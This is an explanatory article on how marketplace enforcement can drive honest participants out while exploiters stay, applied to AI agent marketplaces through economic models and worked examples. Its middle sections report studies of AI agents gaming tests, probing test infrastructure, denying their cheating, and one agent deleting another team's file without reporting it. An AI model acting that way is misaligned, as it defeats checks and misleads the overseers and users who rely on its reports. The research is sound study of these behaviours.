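# Oversight Rules That Drive Honest Agents Out and Leave Harmful Ones Behind

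## What does it mean for a rule to drive honest participants out?

Rules that protect a market from fraud impose costs on the participants who obey them. Enforcement-driven exit occurs when those costs, or errors in enforcing the rules, push honest participants out of a market while the participants the rules target stay. It is closely related to adverse selection, in which the terms of a market attract or keep the worse participants because quality is hidden. Economists have studied adverse selection since 1970, mostly in markets for used cars, insurance and jobs. The problem now also arises in markets where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person or firm, buy, sell and work.

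Suppose a thousand developers sell on a marketplace for agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an AI agent a task. Nine hundred are honest, and the other hundred are exploiters, who profit from deceiving or harming buyers and comply only when forced to. Here, the exploiters sell skills that copy passwords. After complaints, the operator introduces a three-week security review and an automatic scanner that suspends any listing it flags. One careful developer sells a bookkeeping skill that has to read invoices from the user's disk. The scanner flags the file access and suspends the listing for a month, and the appeal takes more of her time than the skill is worth to her. She withdraws it, and over a year 449 other honest developers also leave. The operator catches and bans all hundred exploiters, but 60 return under new names with code that the scanner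 does not flag.

The operator can truthfully report a hundred bans, yet exploiters now make up 60 of 510 developers, nearly 12%, up from 10%. These invented numbers show only that the outcome is arithmetically possible.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof gave the standard account of how bad sellers displace good ones in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The owner of a used car knows how good it is but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

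In a simple example, five people value their cars at $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. Buyers value each car at a fifth more than its owner does, so all five should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they offer what the average car on sale is worth to them.

| Cars on sale, by worth to owner | Buyers' offer | Who withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $5,000 (five cars) | $3,600 | Owners of the $4,000 and $5,000 cars |
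| $1,000 to $3,000 (three cars) | $2,400 | Owner of the $3,000 car |
| $1,000 and $2,000 (two cars) | $1,800 | Owner of the $2,000 car |
| $1,000 (one car) | $1,200 | Nobody |

Each withdrawal lowers the average, which lowers the offer and prompts the next withdrawal, until only the worst car sells. That sale creates $200 of value between buyer and seller, instead of the $3,000 that five sales would have created.

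In Akerlof's own version, no car sells at any price. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each unit of quality at one and a half times what owners do. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. That average is worth 3/2 × *p*/2 to a buyer, or three quarters of *p*, which is less than the price. Trade fails because sellers know more than buyers. Akerlof notes that if sellers were as uncertain as buyers about each car, trade would resume.

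Akerlof then applied the model to fraud. A seller who passes off bad goods as good cheats the buyer and also lowers what buyers will pay other sellers, so that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". The cost of dishonesty therefore includes lost legitimate business, which no victim reports.

### Signalling, screening and reputation

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors and barbers. He also warned that they can concentrate power. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) gave him that year's economics prize jointly with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, who are associated with two of the general remedies.

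In signalling, which Spence studied, the informed side does something difficult or expensive to prove its quality. This works only if it is easier or less expensive for a good participant than for a bad one. In screening, which Stiglitz studied, the uninformed side sets terms that lead people to sort themselves. For example, an insurer can offer a cheap policy with a large deductible, which careful drivers take and reckless ones avoid. (Marketplace operators also use "screening" to mean inspection, such as scanning code for malware.) *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) defines reputation as the market's updated belief about a participant's type, given a history of results, reviews and certificates. Reputation works only if that history stays attached to the participant, because an exploiter who can return under a new name escapes a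 bad record.

Whether a signal works depends on who finds it worth sending. Suppose a marketplace offers a "reviewed" badge that adds $500 to a developer's yearly earnings. Passing the review costs an honest developer $300 and an exploiter $900, because the exploiter has to build a clean product first. Only honest developers apply, so buyers can treat the badge as proof of honesty. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the two groups choose differently and others can tell them apart. If exploiters learn to fool the reviewer for $100, the result is pooling, in which everyone applies and the badge carries no information. Buyers will soon stop paying extra for it.

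Now suppose delays and false alarms raise the honest developer's cost to $600 while exploiters still get through for $100. At first only exploiters apply, so the review separates the two groups the wrong way round. The damage is limited while the badge is voluntary, because buyers can learn to ignore it and honest developers can sell without it. If the operator makes the review a condition of listing, an honest developer who clears less than $600 a year has to leave, while an exploiter who clears $200 stays.

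### When the rule itself drives them out

In Akerlof's market, hidden quality lowers the price, and the low price drives good sellers out without any rule. In enforcement-driven exit, the rule itself drives honest participants out, through the burdens it imposes and through its false positives (honest participants whom it wrongly flags, blocks or punishes). This could happen even if prices never changed. The operator cannot target the rule better because quality is hidden. If it knew which hundred developers were exploiters, it would remove them and spare the other nine hundred the review.

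Akerlof's discussion of medical insurance comes closest to this case. As an insurer raises its premium for older people, the applicants who still want a policy are increasingly those who expect to need treatment. He cites a 1956 national survey in which hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. A compliance cost that falls on every seller can similarly drive out honest sellers if exploiters have more to gain from staying. But sick and healthy applicants pay the same premium, while an exploiter who evades a check may bear a lower compliance cost than an honest developer who submits to it.

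The two processes can also reinforce each other. Suppose that in the hypothetical marketplace an honest skill is worth $50 to a buyer, while an exploiter's skill does $150 of damage. When 10% of developers are exploiters, a buyer who picks at random expects to gain $30 and will pay no more than that. After the checks, nearly 12% are exploiters, and the most the buyer will pay falls to about $26.50. An honest developer who stayed despite the checks but needs $28 a sale now leaves because of the lower price.

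The same arithmetic can favour a rule. If the checks had permanently removed 90 exploiters and driven out only ten honest developers, the exploiter share would have dropped to about 1% and a buyer would have paid up to $47.80. Better prices might then have drawn in new honest developers. The case against a check therefore has to rest on who bears its cost and who evades it, not merely on the fact that it costs money.

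### Leaving, moving or ceasing to comply

An honest developer who finds a rule too burdensome can leave the business. She can also move it to a place, legal form or provider that the rule does not cover, which is called regulatory arbitrage. Or she can stay and stop complying, for instance by omitting a declaration that would trigger a review.

These responses look different to the operator. A developer who moves to another market has left this one, but her customers may follow her and lose nothing. A developer who stops complying stays in the market, so a count of departures doesn't include her. She is not yet an exploiter if she still delivers what she promised, but the operator has lost one more way to distinguish her from an exploiter.

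There is some evidence on how easily AI agents stop following rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

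Vaid's experiments show that an agent's honesty depends on its surroundings. They do not show that heavy rules make agents cheat, because Vaid varied what agents saw and not how burdensome a rule was. If surroundings affect honesty in marketplaces where agents can see one another's work, a rule that drives out honest agents could also make those who remain behave worse.

### Number, share and harm

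People often say that a rule "reduced fraud" or "made the market worse" without specifying whether they mean the number of exploiters, the exploiter share (the fraction of remaining participants who are exploiters), or total harm (the sum of the losses exploiters cause). In the hypothetical marketplace, these can move in different directions, depending on what happens to the customers of the 450 honest developers who left.

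| | Honest developers | Exploiters | Exploiter share | Harm per exploiter | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the checks | 900 | 100 | 10% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| After, if those customers leave too | 450 | 60 | 11.8% | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| After, if exploiters win enough of them to double their trade | 450 | 60 | 11.8% | $2,000 | $120,000 |

An operator looking at the middle row could defend the checks because there are fewer exploiters and they do less damage. But a buyer choosing a developer at random would still be worse off than before. In the bottom row, only the number of exploiters has improved. None of the columns includes the honest trade that disappeared, which is the loss Akerlof drew attention to. The number and share of exploiters can also move in opposite directions in a growing market. If honest developers rose to 3,000 and exploiters to 200, the exploiters'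 share would fall to about 6% even though their number had doubled.

A rising share of exploiters is therefore the sign that enforcement has driven honest participants out, but it does not by itself prove that the rule did more harm than good. The number of bans does not measure any of the three quantities.

### Agent marketplaces and what buyers cannot see

An agent marketplace is a platform where people list, hire, buy or sell AI agents or skills for them, or where agents trade for their users. Developers build the agents and skills. Buyers, who may be people, firms or other agents, pay for them. The operator runs the platform and writes its rules. The agents are participants too. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) write in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents "search, negotiate, and transact directly" for the people they represent. They argue that much depends on whether agents work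 within one platform or across several. This also affects how easily a business can move away from a rule.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) adds a reputation system to Akerlof's setting. It simulates a market resembling a freelance site, where language-model agents either bid for jobs or forgo a round's income to train. No participant can observe an agent's skill directly, but everyone can see its reputation, and the platform matches jobs by weighing reputation against price.

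A labour market of agents differs from a human one because a developer can replicate an agent, so a single agent can hold many jobs at once. In the simulation, this concentrated work among the agents with the best reputations, especially when jobs were alike. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 when one participant takes everything, was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. Measuring exploiters as a share of participants can therefore mislead, because one exploiter with a high reputation could do more harm than fifty with none.

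Zhang and colleagues distinguish adverse selection among agents, where the client cannot see what the agent is like, from moral hazard, where the client cannot see what it does. Many AI services charge by the amount of text a model produces, which rewards padding. Much of an agent's work also happens in background files that nobody reads.

Agents differ widely in how honestly they behave. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports the highest rates, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

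Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Faisal also notes that the margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between neighbouring scores mean little. The gap between the top and bottom scores is far too large for the margins of error to explain. Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

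The scores form a gradient with no obvious line between honest agents and exploiters, which is closer to Akerlof's continuous range of qualities than to two types. The scores also describe models rather than the people who build on them. A scrupulous developer can unknowingly sell an agent that cheats in one run out of five, and checking the developer's identity would not reveal the cheating.

A buyer who looks only at finished work will usually miss the difference. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security firm Dreadnode, audited 1,518 records of 22 models attempting cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and for some the pass rate was as much as five times the honest rate. Asking the agent doesn't help much either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports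 that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it. Even the Institute, a specialist evaluator, describes the cheating rates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that reads the agents' records may overlook some cases.

In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, helped cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure, and four of the models cheated more with the anti-cheating prompts than without them.

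## When does tougher enforcement remove the honest first?

A participant's gain is what it would earn in a year without the rule, and its burden is everything it expects the rule to cost it that year. It leaves the market when the burden exceeds the gain.

An honest participant's burden is the cost of complying plus the risk of a wrongful penalty. It stays if

*gain > compliance cost + (false-positive rate × loss from a false positive)*

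An exploiter spends money on evading the rule instead, and runs the risk of a deserved penalty. It stays if

*gain > evasion cost + (detection rate × loss on detection)*

### A worked example

A hypothetical marketplace has 80 honest agents and 20 exploiters. The honest agents' gains are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the exploiters' from 0 to 200, on the assumption that deceiving buyers can pay better than serving them.

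The operator introduces a check. Each honest agent loses 30 by complying, and the check wrongly penalises 10% of them, who each lose another 100. An honest agent's expected burden is therefore 30 + 10% of 100 = 40, so the 32 agents with gains below 40 leave and 48 stay. Each exploiter loses 10 by evading the check, and the operator catches 30% of them, who each lose another 50. An exploiter's expected burden is therefore 10 + 30% of 50 = 25. On average, one exploiter in eight gains less than 25 and leaves, and 17.5 stay.

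There are now fewer exploiters, but they make up 17.5 of 65.5 agents, or 26.7%, where they used to make up 20%. The reason is that 40% of the honest agents left and only 12.5% of the exploiters did. In general,

*exploiters per honest agent after = exploiters per honest agent before × (fraction of exploiters who stay ÷ fraction of honest agents who stay)*

The exploiter share therefore rises exactly when the fraction of honest agents who leave is larger than the fraction of exploiters who leave. Comparing head counts can mislead. If the check had driven out 32 honest agents and only ten exploiters, the exploiter share would still have fallen to about 17%.

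Most of the increase in exploiters' share comes from their larger gains, which let them bear a burden that honest agents can't. How easily they evade the check accounts for only a small part of it. If exploiters faced the same burden of 40 as honest agents, 16 of them would stay and their share would still be 25%. To hold the share at 20%, the operator would have to impose a burden of 80 on exploiters, twice what honest agents bear. Even catching every exploiter would raise their burden only to 60, because each one loses so little when caught.

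### Who is close to leaving

An operator who already has a check and is thinking of tightening it needs to know how many participants of each kind are near the point of leaving. In the example, one more unit of cost for everybody would drive out 0.8 of the 48 remaining honest agents, or 1.7%, and 0.1 of the 17.5 exploiters, or 0.6%. The exploiter share rises if

*honest exit rate × added honest burden > exploiter exit rate × added exploiter burden*

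where an exit rate is the fraction of those remaining who would leave over one more unit. To avoid raising the share, the tighter check would have to cost exploiters about 2.9 times as much as it costs honest agents. Before there was any check, a ratio of two would have been enough. So as the rules get tougher, the operator has to aim them better.

Real gains are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If all 80 honest agents gained 60, a burden of 59 would drive out none and a burden of 61 would drive out all. The average gain and average compliance cost are therefore not much help in predicting how many will leave. Einav and Finkelstein (2011) draw a similar distinction in *Selection in Insurance Markets*. A competitive insurer sets its price by the average cost of its customers, while the case for insuring one more person depends on that person's cost. They also point out that marginal customers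 are hard to study, which is why early empirical work compared averages.

### When the spiral stops

Suppose buyers respond to the worse mix by paying everyone 10 less, which has the same effect as adding 10 to the burden. Eight more honest agents and one more exploiter then leave, raising exploiters' share of the remaining agents to 29.2%. This gives buyers a reason to cut their price again, as in Akerlof's market.

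| | Honest agents | Exploiters | Exploiter share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After the check | 48 | 17.5 | 26.7% |
| After buyers pay 10 less | 40 | 16.5 | 29.2% |
| Where it settles, if buyers keep reacting at the same rate | 34 | 15.8 | 31.6% |

Whether the process ends depends on how strongly buyers react. A cut of 10 in response to a rise of 6.7 percentage points is about 1.5 per point. If buyers keep cutting at that rate, the next cuts shrink to 3.8 and then 1.7, and the market settles in the state shown in the bottom row.

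At 2 per point, the market never settles while any honest agents remain. The first four cuts shrink from 13.4 to 4.8, and an operator watching them might well conclude that the worst was over. The cuts then grow, and the seventh drives out the last honest agent. The tipping point in this example is about 1.7 per point, only a little above the rate at which the market survives.

The spiral stops if it reaches a price at which the sellers who are still willing to sell are, on average, worth that price. Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras (2025), in *Persuasion in Lemons Markets*, write this as

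*p\* = E[θ | c(θ) ≤ p\*]*

where θ is a seller's quality, c(θ) is what it costs her to supply it, and E stands for the average. In one of their examples, bad goods are worth 0 to buyers and cost 1/8 to make, while good ones are worth 1 and cost 1/2. Three quarters of sellers are bad, so the average good is worth 1/4. That doesn't cover a good seller's costs. Good sellers leave, the average drops to zero, and trade ends. With equal numbers of good and bad sellers, buyers would pay 1/2, good sellers would just break even, and nobody would have to leave. The same sellers with the same costs can therefore support a market or not, depending on the mix they start with.

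One group's departure can also push out another group that had no quarrel with the original terms. Einav and Finkelstein give an example with three types of insurance customer:

| Share of customers | Expected claims | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | 5 | 20 |
| 30% | 4 | 7.5 |

Average claims are 6.2, so an insurer can charge 6.2 and everybody buys. If the middle group gets its own policy, average claims among the remaining customers rise to 8. The safest customers won't pay 8, so they leave, even though their own claims would average only 4.

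Full collapses do happen. Einav and Finkelstein cite Cutler and Reber's case study of a Harvard University employee health plan that went into this kind of spiral. Insurers make a collapse more likely when they base each year's price on the previous year's average claims, because every departure then affects the next year's price. But everyone may stay covered despite adverse selection if customers differ little in risk or value insurance highly.

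### How much trade a lemons market can lose

In Akerlof's example, nobody trades at all. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, proved a limit on how much value can be lost in such markets. The "price of anarchy" is the gap between the best possible outcome and the one self-interested people reach by themselves. In the paper's basic setting, a seller who has some private information about an item's quality names a price, and a buyer who has none accepts or refuses it. The paper compares the gains from trade, meaning the value created when an item passes to someone who values it more, with the gains if every worthwhile sale took place.

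Let π be the least probability with which the seller has the worst possible news about the item. Then even the worst equilibrium delivers at least

*π² / 4e*

of the ideal gains, where *e* is about 2.718. The proof starts from the seller who has the worst news. Suspicion can't hurt her, because the buyer can believe nothing worse than the truth. She can always get at least the profit she would make if both sides knew the bad news, and that profit is at least 1/*e* of the gains available in such an open market. Sellers like her turn up with probability at least π, which supplies one factor of π. The remaining π/4 comes from comparing the open market with the ideal: if bad news is common, an item with bad news can't be very much worse than the average item.

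The result requires that buyers' and sellers' personal valuations follow the same well-behaved distribution, such as a uniform or normal one, and that quality not vary too much around its average. No guarantee of this kind is possible without some restriction on what the seller knows, a point Durvasula and Roughgarden credit to earlier work.

The guarantee is also small. It covers 2.3% of the ideal gains if half of sellers have the worst news, and less than 0.4% if one in five does. These are minimums, and in one of the paper's examples a fully informed seller and an uninformed buyer still achieve two thirds of the ideal gains. But results can be very poor when bad news is rare. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and sellers learn only whether their item is in the bottom tenth. If buyers assume every item offered is from the bottom tenth, sellers with better items can't get an acceptable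 price. Only the bottom tenth is then for sale, which confirms the buyers' assumption, and the market achieves less than 1% of the possible gains. The same market also has other equilibria with far larger gains.

So a low exploiter share doesn't protect a market by itself. Buyers' beliefs about the remaining sellers also matter, and a publicised wave of bans could change those beliefs in either direction. The theorem also measures only lost trade. Its quality variable never falls below zero, so it gives no upper bound on the damage done by a skill that steals passwords.

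### Stiglitz and Weiss on safe borrowers

The closest classic result comes from lending. In *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) argue that banks turn away borrowers who are willing to pay a higher interest rate because raising the rate changes who applies. A borrower loses only the collateral if a project fails, leaving the bank to bear the rest of the loss, but keeps everything above the repayment if it succeeds. If two projects have the same average return, the riskier one is therefore worth more to the borrower and less to the bank. As the rate rises, the safest borrowers drop out first.

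Say two people each want to borrow $100 without collateral. One has a safe project that returns $120 for certain. The other has a risky project that returns $150 four times out of five and otherwise nothing, which also averages $120. At 15% interest the safe borrower keeps $5 and the risky one expects to keep $28. The bank collects $115 from the safe borrower and an average of $92 from the risky one, for a return of 3.5%. At 25% the safe borrower would lose $5, so they withdraw. The risky borrower still expects to keep $20. The bank now collects $100 on average for each $100 it lends, so raising the rate has eliminated its profit.

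Interest works here much like a compliance cost in a marketplace. Safe borrowers always pay it in full, while risky ones pay only when things go well.

Stiglitz and Weiss drew the bank's return as rising to a peak and then falling as the interest rate increases, and textbooks copied the drawing. Arnold (2005), in *On the Possibility of Credit Rationing in the Stiglitz-Weiss Model*, showed that the curve can't have that shape in their best-known version. The return may dip, but it is always highest at the highest rate anyone will accept. In the two-borrower example, a bank charging 50% would take the whole $150 whenever the risky project succeeded and earn 20%, while the most it could earn by keeping both borrowers is 8%. This undermines the conclusion that banks will ration credit, since some banks would do better to lend at the higher rate. But Arnold confirms the finding that matters for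 enforcement, which is that safe borrowers leave first.

A bank can demand more collateral so that borrowers share the losses. Stiglitz and Weiss found that this raises the bank's return from any given borrower but can also leave it with a riskier mix of borrowers. Wealthier people can post more collateral and tend to be more willing to gamble, so a higher requirement may shut out cautious people with less money. A marketplace that required a deposit from sellers would have the same problem if its exploiters were better funded than its honest sellers.

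### When the careless leave first

In all these examples, the better participants have the least to gain from staying. When the worse participants have the least to gain, a higher cost drives them out first and improves the market. De Meza and Webb (1987) reached this conclusion about lending in *Too much investment*. Under assumptions they considered plausible, hidden information leads to too much investment, and raising the interest rate above the market level restores the efficient amount.

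Suppose every project pays $150 on success and nothing on failure, and borrowers differ only in how often they succeed. Each needs to borrow $100 and could earn $15 doing something else. At 20% interest, a borrower who succeeds nine times in ten expects to make $27 and one who succeeds six times in ten expects to make $18, so both borrow. At 30%, they expect to make $18 and $12, so only the borrower who succeeds less often leaves.

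Insurance economists call it advantageous selection when the people who take part are the more careful ones. *Propitious Selection in Insurance* (Hemenway, 1992) reported survey evidence that people who bought liability cover for their cars were less likely than others to drink and drive. The same cautious temperament makes people avoid risks and insure against them. Einav and Finkelstein describe similar findings for long-term care insurance in the United States, where cautious people were more likely to buy cover and less likely to enter a nursing home. The evidence across insurance markets is mixed, with adverse selection in some, advantageous selection in others and no detectable selection in the rest.

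de Meza and Webb (2001), in *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*, worked out what this means for policy. Careful customers keep premiums low, and the low premiums attract reckless people who would not otherwise bother to insure. A tax on insurance drives the reckless out, and it can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. The result depends on policies and claims being costly to administer.

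A marketplace may contain both patterns at once. Suppose the worked example still has 80 honest agents, but ten of the 20 exploiters are spammers who gain only 4 each, while the other ten gain more than 100 each. A flat charge of 5 drives out all the spammers and four honest agents, and the exploiter share falls from 20% to under 12%. If the operator then raises the charge to 50, another 36 honest agents leave and no exploiters do. The share is back at 20%, and any further increase makes it worse than it was before the charge. Whether tougher enforcement helps therefore depends on how strict enforcement already is, and the success of a light check is weak evidence that a heavier one will work.

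### Participants who change sides

The biggest omission in the participation model is that honest agents can become dishonest. Stiglitz and Weiss showed that higher interest rates change what borrowers do as well as who borrows. Suppose a borrower with a $100 loan can choose between a safe project that returns $130 and a gamble that returns $135 three times out of four and otherwise nothing. At 10% interest, the borrower keeps $20 from the safe project and an average of $18.75 from the gamble. At 20%, the borrower keeps $10 from the safe project and an average of $11.25 from the gamble. The borrower then switches to the gamble, even though it returns far less on average before repayment, because the bank bears the loss when it fails.

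An honest agent whose burden exceeds its gain can similarly leave and earn nothing, or stay and become an exploiter if that still pays. If ten of the 32 honest agents who would have left the example marketplace became exploiters instead, it would have 27.5 exploiters rather than 17.5, and their share would be 36%. The rule would then have increased the number of exploiters as well as their share. Switching can also work in a rule's favour, since an exploiter who can trade honestly may start doing so once cheating costs more than compliance.

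An operator who sees more cheating after introducing a rule can't tell from the total whether honest agents left or stayed and started cheating. Insurers have the same problem. If insured people make more claims, riskier people may have bought insurance, or insured people may have become less careful. Einav and Finkelstein show that a simple comparison of claims does not separate the two. Following the same agents before and after the rule would help.

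*The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform where the proportions of trustworthy and untrustworthy sellers respond to the commission and to the accuracy of the reputation system. More accurate ratings benefit trustworthy sellers but can lower the average welfare of all sellers, because the untrustworthy ones lose. Complaints from sellers as a group are therefore a poor guide to whether a rule hurts the honest ones.

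The participation model also leaves out where the customers of departing agents go. If they go to the honest agents who remain, those agents' gains rise and fewer of them will leave, which counteracts the price spiral. If they go to exploiters, the exploiters can bear a heavier burden. The model also leaves out that new participants may arrive and banned ones may return. It includes a false positive only as an average loss. A 10% chance of losing 100 adds 10 to the burden of a firm with many products, but a developer who lives on the income from a single skill may leave rather than take the risk.

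## Why do penalties often miss the participants who do harm?

In the participation model, a penalty deters an exploiter only if the operator detects the misconduct and the exploiter then loses something. But operators make mistakes, and an exploiter may return under a new name or own too little to pay a fine. These problems weaken the penalty for exploiters, and attempts to compensate often place a greater burden on honest participants.

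### Errors in both directions

The economist Ivan Png analysed mistaken verdicts in 1986. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, describes his approach as one in which people choose whether to comply with a rule or violate it. Courts sometimes make two kinds of mistake that push people towards violation. They acquit people who violated the rule, which makes violating it more rewarding, and they punish people who complied, which makes compliance less rewarding.

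Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, give the condition for deterring someone who cares only about average outcomes:

*fine ÷ gain from cheating > 1 ÷ (1 − wrongful-penalty rate − missed-violation rate)*

Suppose cheating would add 60 to a seller's earnings, and the operator penalises 10% of honest sellers and misses 70% of cheats. Cheating then raises a seller's chance of being fined from 10% to 30%, so the fine must exceed 300, five times the gain, to deter it. With perfect checks, any fine over 60 would be enough.

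In the participation model, errors change how often the operator wrongly fines honest sellers and how often it catches exploiters. A fine of 300 costs an honest seller 30 on average, so an honest seller who earns less than 30 from the marketplace leaves. If the operator cuts the fine to keep her, cheating becomes profitable again, so a fine alone can't both deter cheating and keep every honest seller in the market.

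In *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, Chakraborty and McAfee describe Png's solution as a penalty combined with a subsidy. In this example, the operator could fine each flagged seller 270 and pay every other seller 30. On average, an honest seller would lose 27 in fines and collect 27 in payments. A cheat would lose 81 and collect 21, a net loss that cancels the 60 gained by cheating.

Chakraborty and McAfee extend the analysis to people whose gains from cheating differ. They prove that a suitable penalty schedule exists, at least approximately, if and only if the evidence can distinguish the patterns of behaviour that the penalty should treat differently. If a scanner reports only that a skill reads files, an invoice tool and a password thief can produce the same report, and any fine based on that report would treat them the same. Even with better evidence, the subsidy fails if one seller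 can collect it under 50 names, and the fine fails if the seller can't pay 270.

### How people respond to mistaken penalties

Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory on students in Milan. Each student had ten euros and could take ten more from a partner, at the risk of a ten-euro fine. When every thief was fined and no one else was, 29.2% of the 48 students in the first study stole. The figure rose to 81.3% when half of the thieves escaped the fine, and to 86.5% when every thief was fined but so were half of the students who hadn't stolen.

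In a second study with 144 students, wrongful fines again led to more stealing than missed thefts did, with 91.7% of students stealing compared with 75.0%. The gap disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting sums so that theft was worth the same to the students in both cases. The students' attitude to risk therefore explains the difference better than resentment of unjust fines does.

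The fine in these experiments only equalled the gain from theft, so any error made stealing profitable. A larger fine might have worked. The students also couldn't leave the game, so the results apply to honest participants who start cheating, not to those who leave.

Research on whether penalties drive participants out is mainly theoretical. Rizzolli and Stanca credit Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell with the point that mistaken verdicts discourage people from taking part in useful activities. In Immordino and Polo's model of innovating firms (*Judicial Errors and Innovative Activity*, 2008), wrongful penalties reduce the effort firms put into innovation.

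Honest participants who stay may become too cautious. In Schwartz's main example, a driver who can't predict what speed a court will consider reasonable may drive more slowly than is sensible. Similarly, a developer who can't predict what a scanner will flag may remove a useful feature. Schwartz describes an argument that this excess caution disappears if people pay only for harm that their breach caused. Suppose the best height for a fence around a cricket ground is ten feet, but a court demands 11. An owner who is liable only for balls that an 11-foot fence would have stopped still has no reason to build higher than ten. But an operator that suspends a developer's whole account over one flagged listing imposes a loss far larger than any harm from that listing, which gives the developer good reason to be overcautious.

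Some economists dispute that wrongful penalties weaken deterrence as much as missed violations do. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argues that people who commit a crime can still be wrongly convicted of someone else's. The risk of mistaken identity therefore falls on the guilty as well as the innocent, and has little effect on whether people choose to commit crimes. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that wrongful convictions leave deterrence unharmed only in very limited circumstances.

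Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, again reject the equal-effect view, partly because people who obey the law are less likely to face a court (a reason they give in the working-paper version). This reason is weaker in a marketplace where a scanner examines every listing. Even if a wrongful penalty tempts nobody to cheat, it can still drive an honest seller out.

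### When exploiters are rare

A fairly accurate check can flag more honest agents than exploiters when exploiters are rare. Suppose 100 of a marketplace's 10,000 agents are exploiters, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest agents. It flags 90 exploiters and 495 honest agents, so about five in six flags are wrong. If 2,000 of the agents were exploiters, the same check would flag 1,800 of them and 400 honest agents, and most flags would be right.

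If the operator bans every agent the check flags and none returns, the exploiter share still falls from 1% to 0.1%, leaving 9,405 honest agents and ten exploiters. But each further round removes more honest agents for each exploiter it catches. The first round removes 5.5 honest agents per exploiter. A second round that made fresh mistakes at the same rates would remove 470 honest agents and nine exploiters, or about 52 honest agents per exploiter.

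Exploiters' share of the marketplace rises if banned exploiters come back and banned honest agents don't. After 12 monthly rounds, about 5,350 honest agents and all 100 exploiters would remain, and the exploiters' share would have nearly doubled to 1.8%. So a check that seems effective in theory can make the market worse if new names are easy to get.

### Names that cost nothing

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what a community loses when its members can change names freely. They describe an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Someone who claimed to be a 15-year-old girl deceived the group for months. Members then agreed to give a coordinator information confirming that they were parents. Many parents stopped posting, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. In another case, a woman who invented illnesses and abuse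 moved from one support group to the next as members found her out.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, members of a large community meet in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get one point each. A member who cheats a cooperator gets two points and the cooperator loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. In each round some members leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up the record attached to a name, but nobody can tell whether a new name belongs to a new person.

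When members must keep their names, they can welcome newcomers and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. But a cheat who can change names at will can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. Members could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but then one accidental keystroke would end cooperation for everybody.

A more robust arrangement requires newcomers to cooperate even though established members cheat them some of the time. This makes a good record worth more than a new name, so members have a reason to behave well and keep their names. Friedman and Resnick mention traders of *Magic* game cards, among whom a person without a reputation had to send a card first and hope the other would send one back.

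Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better than dues when the community is large and members occasionally make mistakes. If a fraction *α* of members leaves in each round, the best average payoff is about

*1 − α ÷ (2 − α)*

where full cooperation would give 1. The loss is about 5% if a tenth of members leave each round, and 11% if a fifth do. It is unavoidable because a newcomer has to do sufficiently worse than an established member to make cheating and starting again unattractive. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer value from newcomers to established members, and even that destroys some value.

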